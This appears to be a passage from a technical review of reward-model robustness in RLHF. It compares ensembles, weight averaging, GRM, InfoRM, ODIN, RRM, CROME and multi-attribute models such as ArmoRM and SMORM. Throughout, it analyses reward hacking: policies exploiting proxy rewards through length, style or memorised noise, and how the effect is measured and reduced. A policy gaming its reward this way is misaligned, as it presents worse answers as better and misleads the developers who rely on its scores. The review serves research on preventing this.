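$$\phi_{WARM} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

Averaging the members' weights produces one network, which takes the same compute to run as any single member. The average works because the members start from the same pretraining and stay close enough to each other, whereas averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense. Because the members must share their pretraining, the method can't use the separately pretrained members that Eisenstein and colleagues found most valuable.

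Ramé and colleagues explain the benefit of weight averaging with a simplified model in which each training run learns a given feature $j$ with probability $p_j$. When many reward models' scores are averaged, the feature's influence is proportional to $p_j$. When the models' weights are averaged, the feature must be present in two layers at once, so its influence is proportional to $p_j^2$. If 90% of runs learn one feature and 20% learn another, an ensemble gives the common feature 4.5 times the influence of the rare one, and weight averaging gives it about 20 times. If the rare features are mostly memorised noise, weight averaging suppresses that noise more strongly than an ensemble does.

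An experiment with 25% reversed labels supports this. The averaged network reproduced fewer of the wrong training labels than an ensemble and was more accurate on unfamiliar summaries. But a feature that every run learns has $p_j = 1$, which squaring leaves unchanged. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every member relies on length, the averaged model probably will too.

Ramé and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and had PaLM-L, a large language model, compare the results. A policy trained against an average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons with one trained against the best single reward model. Scores from a separate, larger reward model showed the familiar rise and fall for every method, though the fall came later when more models were averaged. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the fall but did not raise the peak. The only ensembles they tested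 had two networks, and an average of two networks did better.

*UMM-RM* applies merging to a mixture of experts, a network that sends each input to a few of several specialised parts. It first converts an ordinary reward model into such a mixture, a step known as upcycling, and later merges the parts. Merging can avoid the slower scoring that mixtures usually bring, which matters when a policy needs millions of scores. As with WARM, merging can cancel errors that differ between the parts, but there is no reason to expect it to cancel errors they all share.

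### Keeping general features and discarding irrelevant ones

Other remedies change what a single reward model learns. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, the concern is that a new output layer with random weights distorts the network's pretrained features in the first stages of training. The remedy, called GRM, keeps the original layer that predicts words alongside the new reward head, and trains both on the same hidden states:

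$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{BT} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{text}$$

In the simplest version, $\mathcal{L}_{text}$ falls as the word-predicting layer gives the preferred answer a higher probability, so the hidden states must stay useful for writing text as well as for judging it.

The extra term comes from a derivation in which a reward model is trained to fit the comparisons while an adversarial policy is optimised for high scores, subject to a KL penalty. The best such policy has an exact formula, and substituting it turns the training objective into the BT loss plus text-generation losses. GRM then loosens the link between reward and policy that this substitution depends on, so the derivation does not guarantee that the finished reward model resists an adversarial policy.

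These are the accuracies of reward models built on a 2-billion-parameter network and trained on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference datasets:

| Training pairs | Method | Unified-Feedback (ID) | HHH-Alignment (OOD) | MT-Bench (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | BT loss only | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | Ensemble of three | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
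| 40,000 | BT loss only | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | Ensemble of three | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

With 400,000 training pairs, GRM was more accurate than the BT model by 1.1 points on familiar data and 6.4 points on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Even when trained on only 40,000 pairs, GRM was more accurate on both unfamiliar datasets than the BT model trained on 400,000. It was slightly less accurate on familiar data, so a developer who chose between those two models by held-out accuracy would have picked the one that generalised worse.

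Pretrained features were not enough on their own, since a reward model with a frozen network and a trainable head had only 63.8% accuracy on familiar data and 66.4% on HHH-Alignment. GRM did not always beat other remedies. The ensemble of three was slightly better than GRM on MT-Bench with 400,000 pairs. On RewardBench, the ensemble averaged 71.0%, compared with 70.8% for GRM with its usual head and 71.5% for GRM with a simpler linear head.

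For the optimisation experiments, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled 20,000 pairs from the same collection. In best-of-n sampling with up to 405 samples, a 7-billion-parameter GRM proxy reached a gold score of 1.5, and the ordinary BT proxy reached 0.5. Under PPO, the ordinary proxies' gold scores began to fall early in training, while GRM's kept rising. With a quarter of the labels reversed, GRM's gold score still peaked above 1.0 and did not decline significantly.

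*InfoRM* (2024) uses an information bottleneck, which removes information where GRM tries to keep it. The first part of the reward model compresses the prompt and answer into a short list of numbers, and the second part computes the score from that list alone. Training favours lists that predict human preferences and penalises, with a coefficient $\beta$, any other information they carry about the text. If the penalty works as intended, irrelevant patterns in the training pairs don't affect the score, so a policy has fewer of them to exploit.

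The compressed list can also help detect reward hacking. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures how far each answer lies from the starting policy's answers in this space, using the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where those answers vary less. If their standard deviation is 1 along one direction and 0.5 along another, a shift of 3 counts as 3 in the first and 6 in the second. Hacked answers were much further away than other answers, including non-hacked ones from the optimised policy.

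This kind of measure flags answers by distance rather than disagreement, which addresses a weakness that Eisenstein and colleagues identified in ensembles. The models in an ensemble can agree confidently about answers far from anything in their training data. But GPT-4 labelled the hacked answers, so the result covers only the kinds of reward hacking that GPT-4 can recognise. The measure could also miss a policy that drops caveats or omits a legal condition, because its answers may stay close to ordinary ones.

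### Removing a bias chosen in advance

*ODIN* (2024) addresses length bias by training two heads on a shared network: a length head, whose score follows the length of the answer, and a quality head, whose score is meant to be independent of it. The length head captures the part of the annotators' preference that length explains, and RL uses only the quality head. *ODIN* compares methods by quality at each answer length instead of by a single win rate, because a judge that favours long answers would inflate the win rates of policies that write them. Its policies offered a better trade-off between quality and length with both PPO and ReMax, another RL algorithm. Careful tuning of ordinary training also reduced length bias, but the best settings depended on one another, and no general rule for choosing them emerged.

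Separating length from quality removes unwarranted preference for length, but also some that is warranted. If a complete answer needs more words, the training procedure attributes part of its quality to length. *ODIN* leaves other kinds of reward hacking to future work.

*RRM* (2024) addresses any preference unrelated to the prompt, such as a preference for length or a particular format. To teach the reward model to distinguish these artefacts from signals that depend on the prompt, such as whether the answer addresses the question, the method adds training pairs in which one or both answers were written for other prompts. An answer written for the prompt should beat one written for another prompt, and two answers written for other prompts should tie, even if one is more polished.

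A label of one half expresses such a tie. For a score gap $g$, the loss is then

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(g) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-g)$$

which is lowest, at 0.69, when the gap is zero, and rises to 1.13 when the gap is 2. A reward model that always favours headings or lists pays this cost whenever one of two irrelevant answers has them. The method is therefore aimed at the behaviour that LeVine and colleagues saw when their reward model kept preferring the same summaries after the source text had become unreadable. *RRM* reports both higher test accuracy and better policies. The augmentation can't correct a preference that appears only in relevant answers, such as a liking for a confident tone about the right subject.

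*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) starts with a causal graph of the attributes that should affect quality. A language model rewrites answers to change particular attributes while leaving the rest unchanged, and the reward model trains on the resulting pairs. Training can be more precise than with *RRM*'s exchanged answers because each pair isolates one cause. But the method depends on the graph including every relevant attribute and on the language model changing only the intended ones. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) also takes a causal approach.

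### Where the prompts and judges came from

Zhang and colleagues' criticism is that researchers tested such remedies mostly on the reward model's own distribution. Five of the studies compare as follows:

| Experiment | Reward model's training data | Prompts for optimisation | Judge | Separate OOD test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Policy answers to general instructions, labelled by the gold model | Same pool | The gold model that supplied the labels | None |
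| Coste and colleagues | Policy answers to AlpacaFarm instructions, labelled by the gold model | AlpacaFarm | The gold model that supplied the labels | None; reversed labels in some runs |
| Eisenstein and colleagues: Reddit summaries | Human comparisons of summaries | Reddit posts | Larger reward model trained on the same data; PaLM 2 | Agreement between reward models on optimised answers |
| Eisenstein and colleagues: helpfulness | Half of a human preference dataset | The other half | Larger reward model trained on the same data; PaLM 2 | Agreement between reward models on selected answers |
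| Eisenstein and colleagues: factual news summaries | ANLI, which labels whether one text supports another | XSum news articles | Larger model trained on ANLI | The optimisation itself uses another dataset |
| Ramé and colleagues | GPT-3 summaries of Reddit posts, labelled by PaLM-L | Reddit posts | PaLM-L; a larger reward model | 92,000 pairs of summaries by other language models |
| GRM | Unified-Feedback, relabelled by the gold model | Unified-Feedback | Gold model trained on all of Unified-Feedback | Accuracy on HHH-Alignment, MT-Bench and RewardBench |

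The criticism is accurate about the prompts used for optimisation. In every experiment except the news one, the policy was trained on the same kind of prompt as the reward model. GRM's PPO runs used the same 20,000 examples for both the reward model and the policy, with another 1,000 set aside for evaluation.

These researchers did, however, consider distribution shift. GRM's accuracy tests used three datasets with unfamiliar prompts and answers, and one of the paper's main claims is that GRM's gains are larger on such data. Ramé and colleagues name shift as one of the two problems WARM should solve, and they built a test set of summaries from language models that had not contributed to the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues focused on the shift that optimisation causes. Even the experiments without a separate test for shift involve the change in answers that comes with optimisation.

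WARM's test set is not a fully independent check, because Ramé and colleagues used it to rank their ten reward models and choose which to average. Some of the averaged model's accuracy on it may come from that choice. The test set also covers the same task as the training data, and only the writers of the summaries differ.

Only the news experiment used prompts that clearly differed from the reward model's training data, and its results were less encouraging than the others. Ensembles offered relatively small improvements, and separate pretraining hardly helped. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect the narrow objective is the reason, since every reward model for factual consistency favours short summaries. The unfamiliar articles could also have contributed. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because it has no matching run with a reward model trained on news summaries.

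Another weakness is that its judge, the larger model, was trained on ANLI like the smaller ones, so it was also scoring unfamiliar text and could share their errors. Every other judge in the table except PaLM 2 is also related to the reward models in some way. PaLM-L labelled WARM's training pairs before it compared the policies, which makes the standard consistent but hides any errors in PaLM-L's judgements. A convincing test of optimisation on new prompts would need a judge that is reliable on those prompts and was trained on different data from the reward models.

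Accuracy on unfamiliar pairs is a poor substitute for that test. On WARM's unfamiliar summaries, averaging two reward models raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, yet policies trained against averaged models were clearly better. In one of the best-of-n experiments, the second most accurate reward model on that test set selected better summaries than the most accurate one. GRM's 6.4-point gain on HHH-Alignment is good evidence that it ranks unfamiliar answers better, but does not show how a policy would perform after thousands of PPO updates on unfamiliar prompts. Zhang and colleagues later tested GRM and ODIN in optimisation runs of that kind.

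## Attribute ratings: how they are collected, modelled and scored on benchmarks

Attribute ratings can help a reward model only if they are reliable. The two main datasets differ mostly in who did the rating.

### Ratings by people

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 21,362 answers, two for each of 10,681 prompts. Annotators rated every answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Language models wrote 94% of the answers, and over 95% of the prompts came from a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations.

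One example in the annotators' guidelines gives a short paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, yes or no. The guidelines rate two answers:

| | "No" | "There are no religious comments in the paragraph." |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4 | 3 |
| Correctness | 4 | 4 |
| Coherence | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | 0 | 1 |
| Verbosity | 0 | 2 |
| Plain average | 2.4 | 2.8 |

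Both answers are right, but the first is more helpful because the prompt asked for a yes or a no. The second still has the higher average, because a plain average treats higher complexity and verbosity as better. A 4 for complexity means expert vocabulary and a 4 for verbosity means a very long answer, either of which may be better or worse depending on the prompt. One version of SMORM scores answers by the plain average of its predicted attributes.

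Reliable human ratings are expensive. Wang, Dong and colleagues used about 1,000 annotators in the United States. At least three rated each answer, and two more joined when the helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points. Agreement was poor at first, at 0.47 for helpfulness and 0.17 for coherence on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Clearer instructions, human reviews and the removal of unreliable annotators raised these to 0.71 and 0.39. Dropping samples on which annotators still disagreed strongly about helpfulness raised them to 0.79 and 0.43. In total, the researchers discarded about half of the annotations. The final agreement is therefore partly a result of the filtering, and the dataset contains few answers that divide opinion.

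The five ratings also partly overlap. Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, so if a model overestimates an answer's helpfulness, it will probably overestimate its correctness too. Verbosity has a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness. Wang, Dong and colleagues argue that a model trained on comparisons may mistake length for quality, and that predicting verbosity separately teaches a model to tell the two apart.

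### Ratings by GPT-4

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) replaced the annotators with GPT-4. They collected 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn from a pool of 17, answer each one. This produced 255,864 answers, though Zhang and colleagues count 240,000. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, none of which describes style, for a total of over a million ratings.

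To reduce bias, Cui and colleagues gave GPT-4 a written standard for every score, had it rate all four answers to a prompt together and required it to give reasons. They also included models of different sizes from the same family in the pool, so that similar writing styles would appear at different levels of quality. But GPT-4 was also in the pool and sometimes rated its own answers. And if GPT-4 fails to detect a false claim, it will tend to overrate every answer that repeats the claim, and collecting more ratings won't correct this. Zhang and colleagues warn that a reward model can inherit such biases and pass them on to the policy.

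An experiment by Cui and colleagues suggests that separate ratings help on unfamiliar data. They trained one reward model on preferences derived from the average of the four attribute ratings, and another on preferences derived from a single overall GPT-4 score. Both models also trained on several human preference datasets. On three test sets related to that training data, their accuracies were within a point of each other. On WebGPT, a set of human comparisons that neither had trained on, the first scored 65.2% and the second 62.0%. However, GPT-4 rated the attributes with four answers side by side but gave the overall scores to one answer at a time, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the difference.

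### Fixed weights and prompt-dependent weights

The simplest improvement on a plain average is a weighted sum. For their 70-billion-parameter reward model, Wang, Dong and colleagues used weights of 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and -0.4 for verbosity. With these weights, the answer "No" scores 7.6 and the longer one scores 6.7, which ranks them correctly.

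They searched for the weights that scored best on RewardBench, then reported the model's score on the same benchmark, 88.8%. The search could fit the weights to the benchmark's general balance between long and short answers, although five weights are too few to fit each of the 2,985 test pairs individually.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, argue that no fixed set of weights suits every prompt. Safety should count heavily when a user asks for something dangerous and hardly at all when a user asks for help with maths. Their model, ArmoRM, predicts 19 attributes, and a small gating network reads the prompt and sets the weights:

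$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\,\big[r_k(x,y) - \lambda_k\, r_{\text{verb}}(x,y)\big]$$

Here $r_k$ is the score for attribute $k$, and the weights $g_k(x)$ are never negative and sum to one. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, while a refusal scores 0.2 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety. If the gate assigns a weight of 0.6 to safety and 0.4 to helpfulness, the refusal gets the higher total, 0.68 against 0.48. If the weights are 0.05 for safety and 0.95 for helpfulness, the answer gets the higher total, 0.87 against 0.24.

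The second term in the brackets corrects for length. Most attribute scores rose with verbosity, so Wang, Xiong and colleagues subtract a multiple $\lambda_k$ of the verbosity score from each. They choose $\lambda_k$ so that the corrected score has no correlation with verbosity over UltraFeedback's answers. That doesn't guarantee zero correlation for an optimised policy, whose answers may be much longer than any in UltraFeedback.

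The gate computes the weights from the prompt alone, so a policy cannot change them through its answer. The policy can still trade one attribute for another at the rate the weights set, and nothing ensures that this rate is sensible for unfamiliar prompts. Prompt-dependent weights also make the model harder to inspect. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for analysing reward models, warns that no single direction in ArmoRM's hidden states represents its reward, because the direction changes with the prompt.

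ArmoRM scored 89.0% on RewardBench, compared with 83.6% for the BT model whose network it reuses. Wang, Xiong and colleagues kept that network frozen and trained only the new parts, including a gate trained on about a million comparisons. They did not train a single new BT head on the same comparisons, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the attribute ratings and how much from the comparisons.

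### Weights from rating entropy

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, criticise both approaches. They regard searching for weights on the benchmark as a data leak, and they object that a gating network needs extra training data and obscures how much each attribute matters. ENCORE computes the weights directly from the ratings:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}, \qquad H_k = -\sum_z p_k(z)\log p_k(z)$$

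where $p_k(z)$ is the share of answers that received rating $z$ on attribute $k$. The entropy $H_k$ is zero when every answer gets the same rating and highest when the ratings are spread evenly over all levels. With five levels and the default $\tau = 2$, the largest possible weight is about 2.2 times the smallest.

ENCORE is based on a pattern that Li and colleagues found in safety data. They had a Llama model rate both answers in about 70,000 preference pairs on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. Rules whose ratings had higher entropy were less accurate at predicting which answer people preferred, with a correlation of -0.84 on one source dataset and -0.96 on the other. On RewardBench's safety tasks, ENCORE scored higher than both an equal weighting of the rules and a Bradley-Terry model.

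There is little reason to expect the pattern to hold for general attributes. A rule that gives every answer the same rating has zero entropy and would receive the largest weight, even though it cannot distinguish between answers. In HelpSteer2, correctness ratings vary about twice as much as coherence ratings, so ENCORE would probably give correctness less weight than coherence. Li and colleagues also prove that training with the BT loss leaves almost no weight on a "maximally entropic" rule, by which they mean one that does not rate better answers higher. But evenly spread ratings can still rank answers perfectly, so the theorem justifies penalising uninformative rules and gives little support for penalising high entropy itself.

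### Attribute-only models on benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on attribute ratings alone, as baselines for SMORM:

| Base model | Ratings | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | UltraFeedback | 50.6% | 50.2% |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | HelpSteer2 | 55.8% | 51.8% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | UltraFeedback | 76.3% | 57.2% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | HelpSteer2 | 66.0% | 52.0% |

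The first model is no better than guessing. Bradley-Terry models built on the same Gemma network scored 68.2% on RewardBench when trained on 400,000 comparisons and 64.2% when trained on 40,000. Attribute ratings can produce strong models, though. Wang, Dong and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model reached 88.8% with HelpSteer2 alone, and its larger network and tuned weights probably both helped.

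Zhang and colleagues cite the Gemma results as evidence that 20,000 human ratings can be more useful than 240,000 machine ratings. But their Mistral results were better with UltraFeedback's machine ratings, by 10 points on RewardBench and 5 on RM-Bench.

They also examined how nine published reward models perform on RM-Bench, where the right answer has the more elaborate style in easy pairs and the plainer style in hard ones. These are the results for the two multi-attribute models and the average of the seven others:

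| | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven single-score models, average | 85.1% | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| ArmoRM | 82.5% | 70.8% | 50.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |

Zhang and colleagues treat the lower scores on easy and normal pairs as a weakness to explain. The lower scores on easy pairs are weak evidence of a weakness, because relying on style raises accuracy there. Nemotron has the smallest gap between easy and hard accuracy of all nine models, at 25 points, compared with 42 for Skywork-Reward. The lower scores on normal pairs are better evidence, but the deficit is only one or two points.

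### When style scores outweigh correctness

To explain the deficit, Zhang and colleagues trained an attribute-only model on HelpSteer2 and measured the gap between the right and the wrong answer on each attribute. If the gaps are $\Delta h_k$ and the weights $w_k$, the right answer wins when

$$\sum_{k \in \text{quality}} w_k\,\Delta h_k \;+\; w_{\text{verb}}\,\Delta h_{\text{verb}} \;+\; w_{\text{comp}}\,\Delta h_{\text{comp}} \;>\; 0$$

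where the quality attributes are helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Both answers in a normal pair have the same style, so their complexity and verbosity gaps should be close to zero. Over all normal pairs the complexity gap did average only 0.17, but its standard deviation was 1.1. With equal weights, a right answer that leads by 0.5 on correctness still loses if its complexity score happens to come out 1.1 lower.

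The full figures suggest that noise in the style scores was only part of the problem. The table gives the average gaps in normalised units, where a positive gap means the right answer scored higher on average. The last column is calculated from the separate averages that Zhang and colleagues report for correctly and wrongly ranked pairs.

| Pairs | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | Sum | Ranked correctly |
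|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | -0.11 | -0.32 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 69% |
| Normal | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 54% |
| Hard | 0.26 | 0.32 | -0.28 | -0.56 | 0.05 | -0.21 | 40% |

On normal pairs, the correctness score did not favour the right answer at all. When one answer was plainer, the score favoured it by 0.32, whether it was right or wrong. The score apparently tracked plain style and missed the errors, so removing the style noise would not have fixed it.

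The hard pairs are more direct evidence that style outweighs quality. Helpfulness and correctness together favoured the right answer by 0.58, but complexity and coherence favoured the wrong one by 0.84. Zhang and colleagues suggest that multi-attribute models do poorly on easy pairs because the longer right answers are penalised for style. That may be true of Nemotron, whose verbosity weight is negative. In their own model, complexity seems to have worked as a bonus, since complexity scores ranked far more easy pairs correctly than hard ones.

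On normal pairs, adding BT training, as SMORM does, raised the average correctness gap to 0.43 and lowered the standard deviation of the complexity gap to 0.33.

### Attributes as a guide for rewriting answers

CROME, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, uses attributes to create training pairs, but its reward model never predicts the attributes. A language model chooses the attributes, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites the answers. The better version in each pair becomes the preferred answer.

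Rewriting an answer can also change irrelevant features. Making it clearer, for example, may make it longer. CROME therefore takes pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, attaches each pair to an unrelated question and labels it a tie. This is similar to *RRM*'s use of answers written for other prompts, and it avoids the need to list the irrelevant features. The researchers also prove that learning the true attributes gets only slightly harder as the number of irrelevant features grows. They assume that changing a quality attribute leaves the irrelevant features unchanged, but acknowledge that this is not always true.

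The table gives average accuracies for 9-billion-parameter models that read both answers and choose one. An open Gemma model generated CROME's training pairs.

| Method | RewardBench | reWordBench | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 80.6% | 60.0% | 20.6 points |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 17.9 points |
| CROME | 85.2% | 67.9% | 17.3 points |

CROME is the most accurate on edited answers, but it leads RRM by 3.2 points there and by 2.6 points on the original pairs, so editing lowers its accuracy by only 0.6 points less than it lowers RRM's. RRM already achieves most of CROME's reduction in the accuracy lost to editing. When Gemini wrote the training pairs, CROME was the most accurate on 21 of the 23 kinds of edit.

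The best version of CROME also depends on the benchmark. The version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. Another version did best on reWordBench. It rewrote the rejected answer to match the content of the preferred one and labelled the two a tie.

In best-of-n sampling, GPT-4 preferred CROME's choice to the standard model's in 28% of comparisons at $n = 4$ and 45% at $n = 32$. The standard model's win rate also rose, from 14% to 22%, because ties became rarer. Excluding ties, CROME won 67% of comparisons at both values, so its advantage stayed the same under stronger selection. Even at $n = 32$, the usual formula gives a KL divergence of only 2.5 from the original policy.

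### What a benchmark score says about reward hacking

High accuracy on one benchmark does not guarantee high accuracy on another. Across the nine published models that Zhang and colleagues compared, the correlation between accuracy on RewardBench and accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs is only about 0.2. Skywork-Reward had the highest RewardBench accuracy, 93.1%, but the second-lowest accuracy on the hard pairs. A low score like this reveals errors that a policy could exploit, but no score can rule out errors that the benchmark's pairs do not test for. Those pairs do not include answers from a policy trained against the reward model being scored.

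Wang, Dong and colleagues trained a policy by PPO with their 70-billion-parameter reward model, giving correctness the largest weight. GPT-4's rating of the policy's answers to a set of test conversations rose from 7.96 to 8.13 out of 10. But the policy's score fell from 0.60 to 0.56 on TruthfulQA, which measures how much probability a model gives to true options in multiple-choice questions. They call this a severe degradation and suspect that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, which would make it a case of prompt shift. A policy trained on HelpSteer2's preferred and rejected answers without a reward model improved to 0.63. They did not run PPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same answers, so the result cannot show whether attribute ratings made the drop smaller or larger.

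## An experiment that adds attribute ratings under distribution shift

Zhang and colleagues ran the kind of comparison the HelpSteer2 study lacked. They trained reward models on the same answers with and without attribute ratings, then optimised policies against both, using prompts from a dataset not used to train the reward models.

Because attribute ratings are scarce, a reward model that predicts only attributes often ranks answers less accurately than a BT model. Averaging the scores of two separate models, one of each kind, would require running every answer through two networks, and the weaker model's mistakes would affect the average. SMORM (joint single- and multi-objective reward model) combines both in one network, so each answer is processed only once. Zhang and colleagues also expected the comparisons to improve the attribute predictions.

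### One network with two heads

SMORM starts from a language model without its word-predicting layer. The prompt and answer go through the network once, and two linear heads use the final hidden state $f(x,y)$. The BT head has a weight vector $w_S$ and outputs one score. The attribute head has a matrix $W_M$ with one column per attribute and outputs the predicted ratings. Training minimises the sum of the two losses:

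$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D_S}\Big[\log\sigma\big(w_S^\top (f(x,y_c)-f(x,y_r))\big)\Big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{D_M}\big\|W_M^\top f(x,y)-\mathbf{r}\big\|_2^2$$

Here $D_S$ is the set of comparisons and $D_M$ the set of rated answers. The two sets can contain entirely different prompts and answers.

Each head learns only from its own loss, but the shared network learns from both. Suppose length alone separated most chosen answers from rejected ones. Hidden states that recorded little besides length would then give a low BT loss but not a low attribute loss, because the second head could not distinguish correct answers from merely long ones. Joint training therefore keeps information about correctness in the hidden states. The loss does not require the BT head to use that information, but Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the BT score should still follow the attributes.

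Accuracy depends on how the two losses are weighted. If the ratings stay on HelpSteer2's scale of 0 to 4, predictions that miss all five attributes by half a point give an attribute loss of 1.25, while a pair whose chosen answer leads by one point gives a BT loss of 0.31. Zhang and colleagues gave the attribute loss a relative weight of 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10 and measured accuracy on RewardBench. The BT head was slightly worse than an ordinary BT model at 10, and the attribute head was slightly worse than an ordinary attribute model at 0.01. At 0.1 and at 1, their default, each head beat the model trained on its loss alone.

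A finished SMORM can score answers in three ways:

| Mode | Score | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMORM-F | BT head alone | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| SMORM-L | Plain average of the predicted attributes | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| SMORM-M | Average of the two scores above | 2.2 | 1.9 |

In this invented example, F and M rank answer A higher, while L ranks answer B higher. M's ranking depends on the scale of the BT scores, which the BT loss does not fix in advance. If the BT scores were a quarter as large, M would rank B higher, by 1.53 to 1.45. Zhang and colleagues do not describe putting the two scores on a common scale.

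SMORM-F is the most interesting mode for studying reward hacking because the policy receives a single score from a BT head, as in ordinary RLHF, and the ratings can affect that score only through the shared network.

### Training on one dataset and optimising on another

The comparisons in the OOD experiment came from Skywork80K, a set of about 80,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues kept only the HelpSteer2 ratings whose answers also appear in Skywork80K, but they do not say how many they kept. Compared with the plain BT model, SMORM therefore had extra labels on some of the text but no extra text. This is a strength of the design, because any advantage must come from the ratings or from how SMORM trains on them.

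They then optimised a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy on 20,000 prompts from Unified-Feedback and set aside another 1,000 for evaluation and best-of-n. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter network trained on all of Unified-Feedback. In the matching in-distribution experiment, the comparisons came from Unified-Feedback too:

| | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for the reward model | 20,000 from Unified-Feedback | About 80,000 from Skywork80K |
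| Attribute ratings | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2, only for answers also in Skywork80K |
| Optimisation and evaluation prompts | Unified-Feedback | Unified-Feedback |
| Gold model's training data | Unified-Feedback | Unified-Feedback |

PPO made one pass through the prompts with no KL penalty, and answers could not exceed 512 tokens. Leaving out the penalty makes this a stress test, so it can't show how much of SMORM's advantage would remain under the penalties developers normally use. Coste and colleagues found that even a small penalty removed the over-optimisation left by their conservative ensembles, so the plain BT model might also have done better with one. The length limit makes the test milder by capping how much a policy can gain from longer answers.

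Besides SMORM and the plain BT model, Zhang and colleagues tested GRM, which also trains the reward model to predict text, and ODIN, which separates length from quality. They also tested combining the scores of a BT model and an attribute model trained separately.

### Gold scores under PPO and best-of-n

Zhang and colleagues present the optimisation results as curves that start from zero, and they give no table of values. With Gemma reward models and unfamiliar prompts, they describe the gold scores as follows:

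| Reward model | PPO | Best-of-n, up to 405 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GRM | Rises | Falls |
| ODIN | Falls | Rises slightly |
| Separate BT and attribute models | Rises steadily, above GRM and ODIN | Rises, above GRM and ODIN but below the plain BT model |
| SMORM-F and SMORM-M | Rises, above all the others | Rises, above all the others |

Only SMORM did well in both columns against every alternative. Its F and M modes performed about equally. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the BT head had absorbed the information in the ratings. A more mundane explanation is that the BT scores vary more than the attribute averages and so dominate M. The separate models are some evidence against this, because adding an attribute model to a plain BT model clearly changed the result.

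Adding attribute ratings made results worse under best-of-n, probably because the attribute model was weak. A Gemma attribute model trained on HelpSteer2 scored only 55.8% on RewardBench, and the one in this experiment was trained on no more ratings than that. If the attribute model adds random, normally distributed errors with the same variance as the useful part of the score, selection gains 29% less quality at every $n$, since $1 - 1/\sqrt{2} = 0.29$. The gold curve would then lie below the plain model's without turning down, as Zhang and colleagues describe. Under PPO, random errors on single answers partly cancel over many updates, so a weak signal that is right on average can still help.

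GRM's results are harder to explain. Its gold score fell under best-of-n, which means that the answer GRM scored highest among the starting policy's samples was, on average, worse than a random one. PPO starts from the same policy and also favours high-scoring answers, yet it raised the gold score. Either PPO moved towards different answers or one of the two results is partly chance. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. Eisenstein and colleagues found that only three of five policies trained in the same way started writing lists, so runs of the same method can give different results.

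The GRM results also call for caution because Zhang and colleagues' own GRM models did poorly on RewardBench. In the test that varied the weight of the attribute loss, they also varied the weight of GRM's text loss. GRM's accuracy fluctuated between about 45% and 65% and always stayed below the plain BT model's. But in their main RewardBench comparison, which takes its baseline figures from the original GRM study, seven of the eight GRM models trained on 40,000 pairs beat the plain BT model. Zhang and colleagues say that they followed the original implementation strictly, but if something went wrong in their GRM training, it could have affected the optimisation runs as well.

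### Familiar prompts were not easier

In the in-distribution experiment, the plain BT model showed typical over-optimisation. Under PPO, its gold score rose slowly and then fell while its proxy score kept climbing. Under best-of-n with Gemma, its gold score fell as $n$ grew. GRM's gold score rose quickly under PPO and then fell too, although the original GRM study had found that it kept rising. Under best-of-n, GRM's gold score rose slowly and levelled off. The gold scores of SMORM-F and SMORM-M rose throughout in both tests.

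Surprisingly, only GRM's best-of-n result was worse in the experiment with unfamiliar prompts than in the one with familiar prompts. The plain Gemma model's gold score fell under best-of-n on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar prompts it ended above the score of the two separate models, which was rising. In PPO training, GRM's score fell late on familiar prompts and rose on unfamiliar ones.

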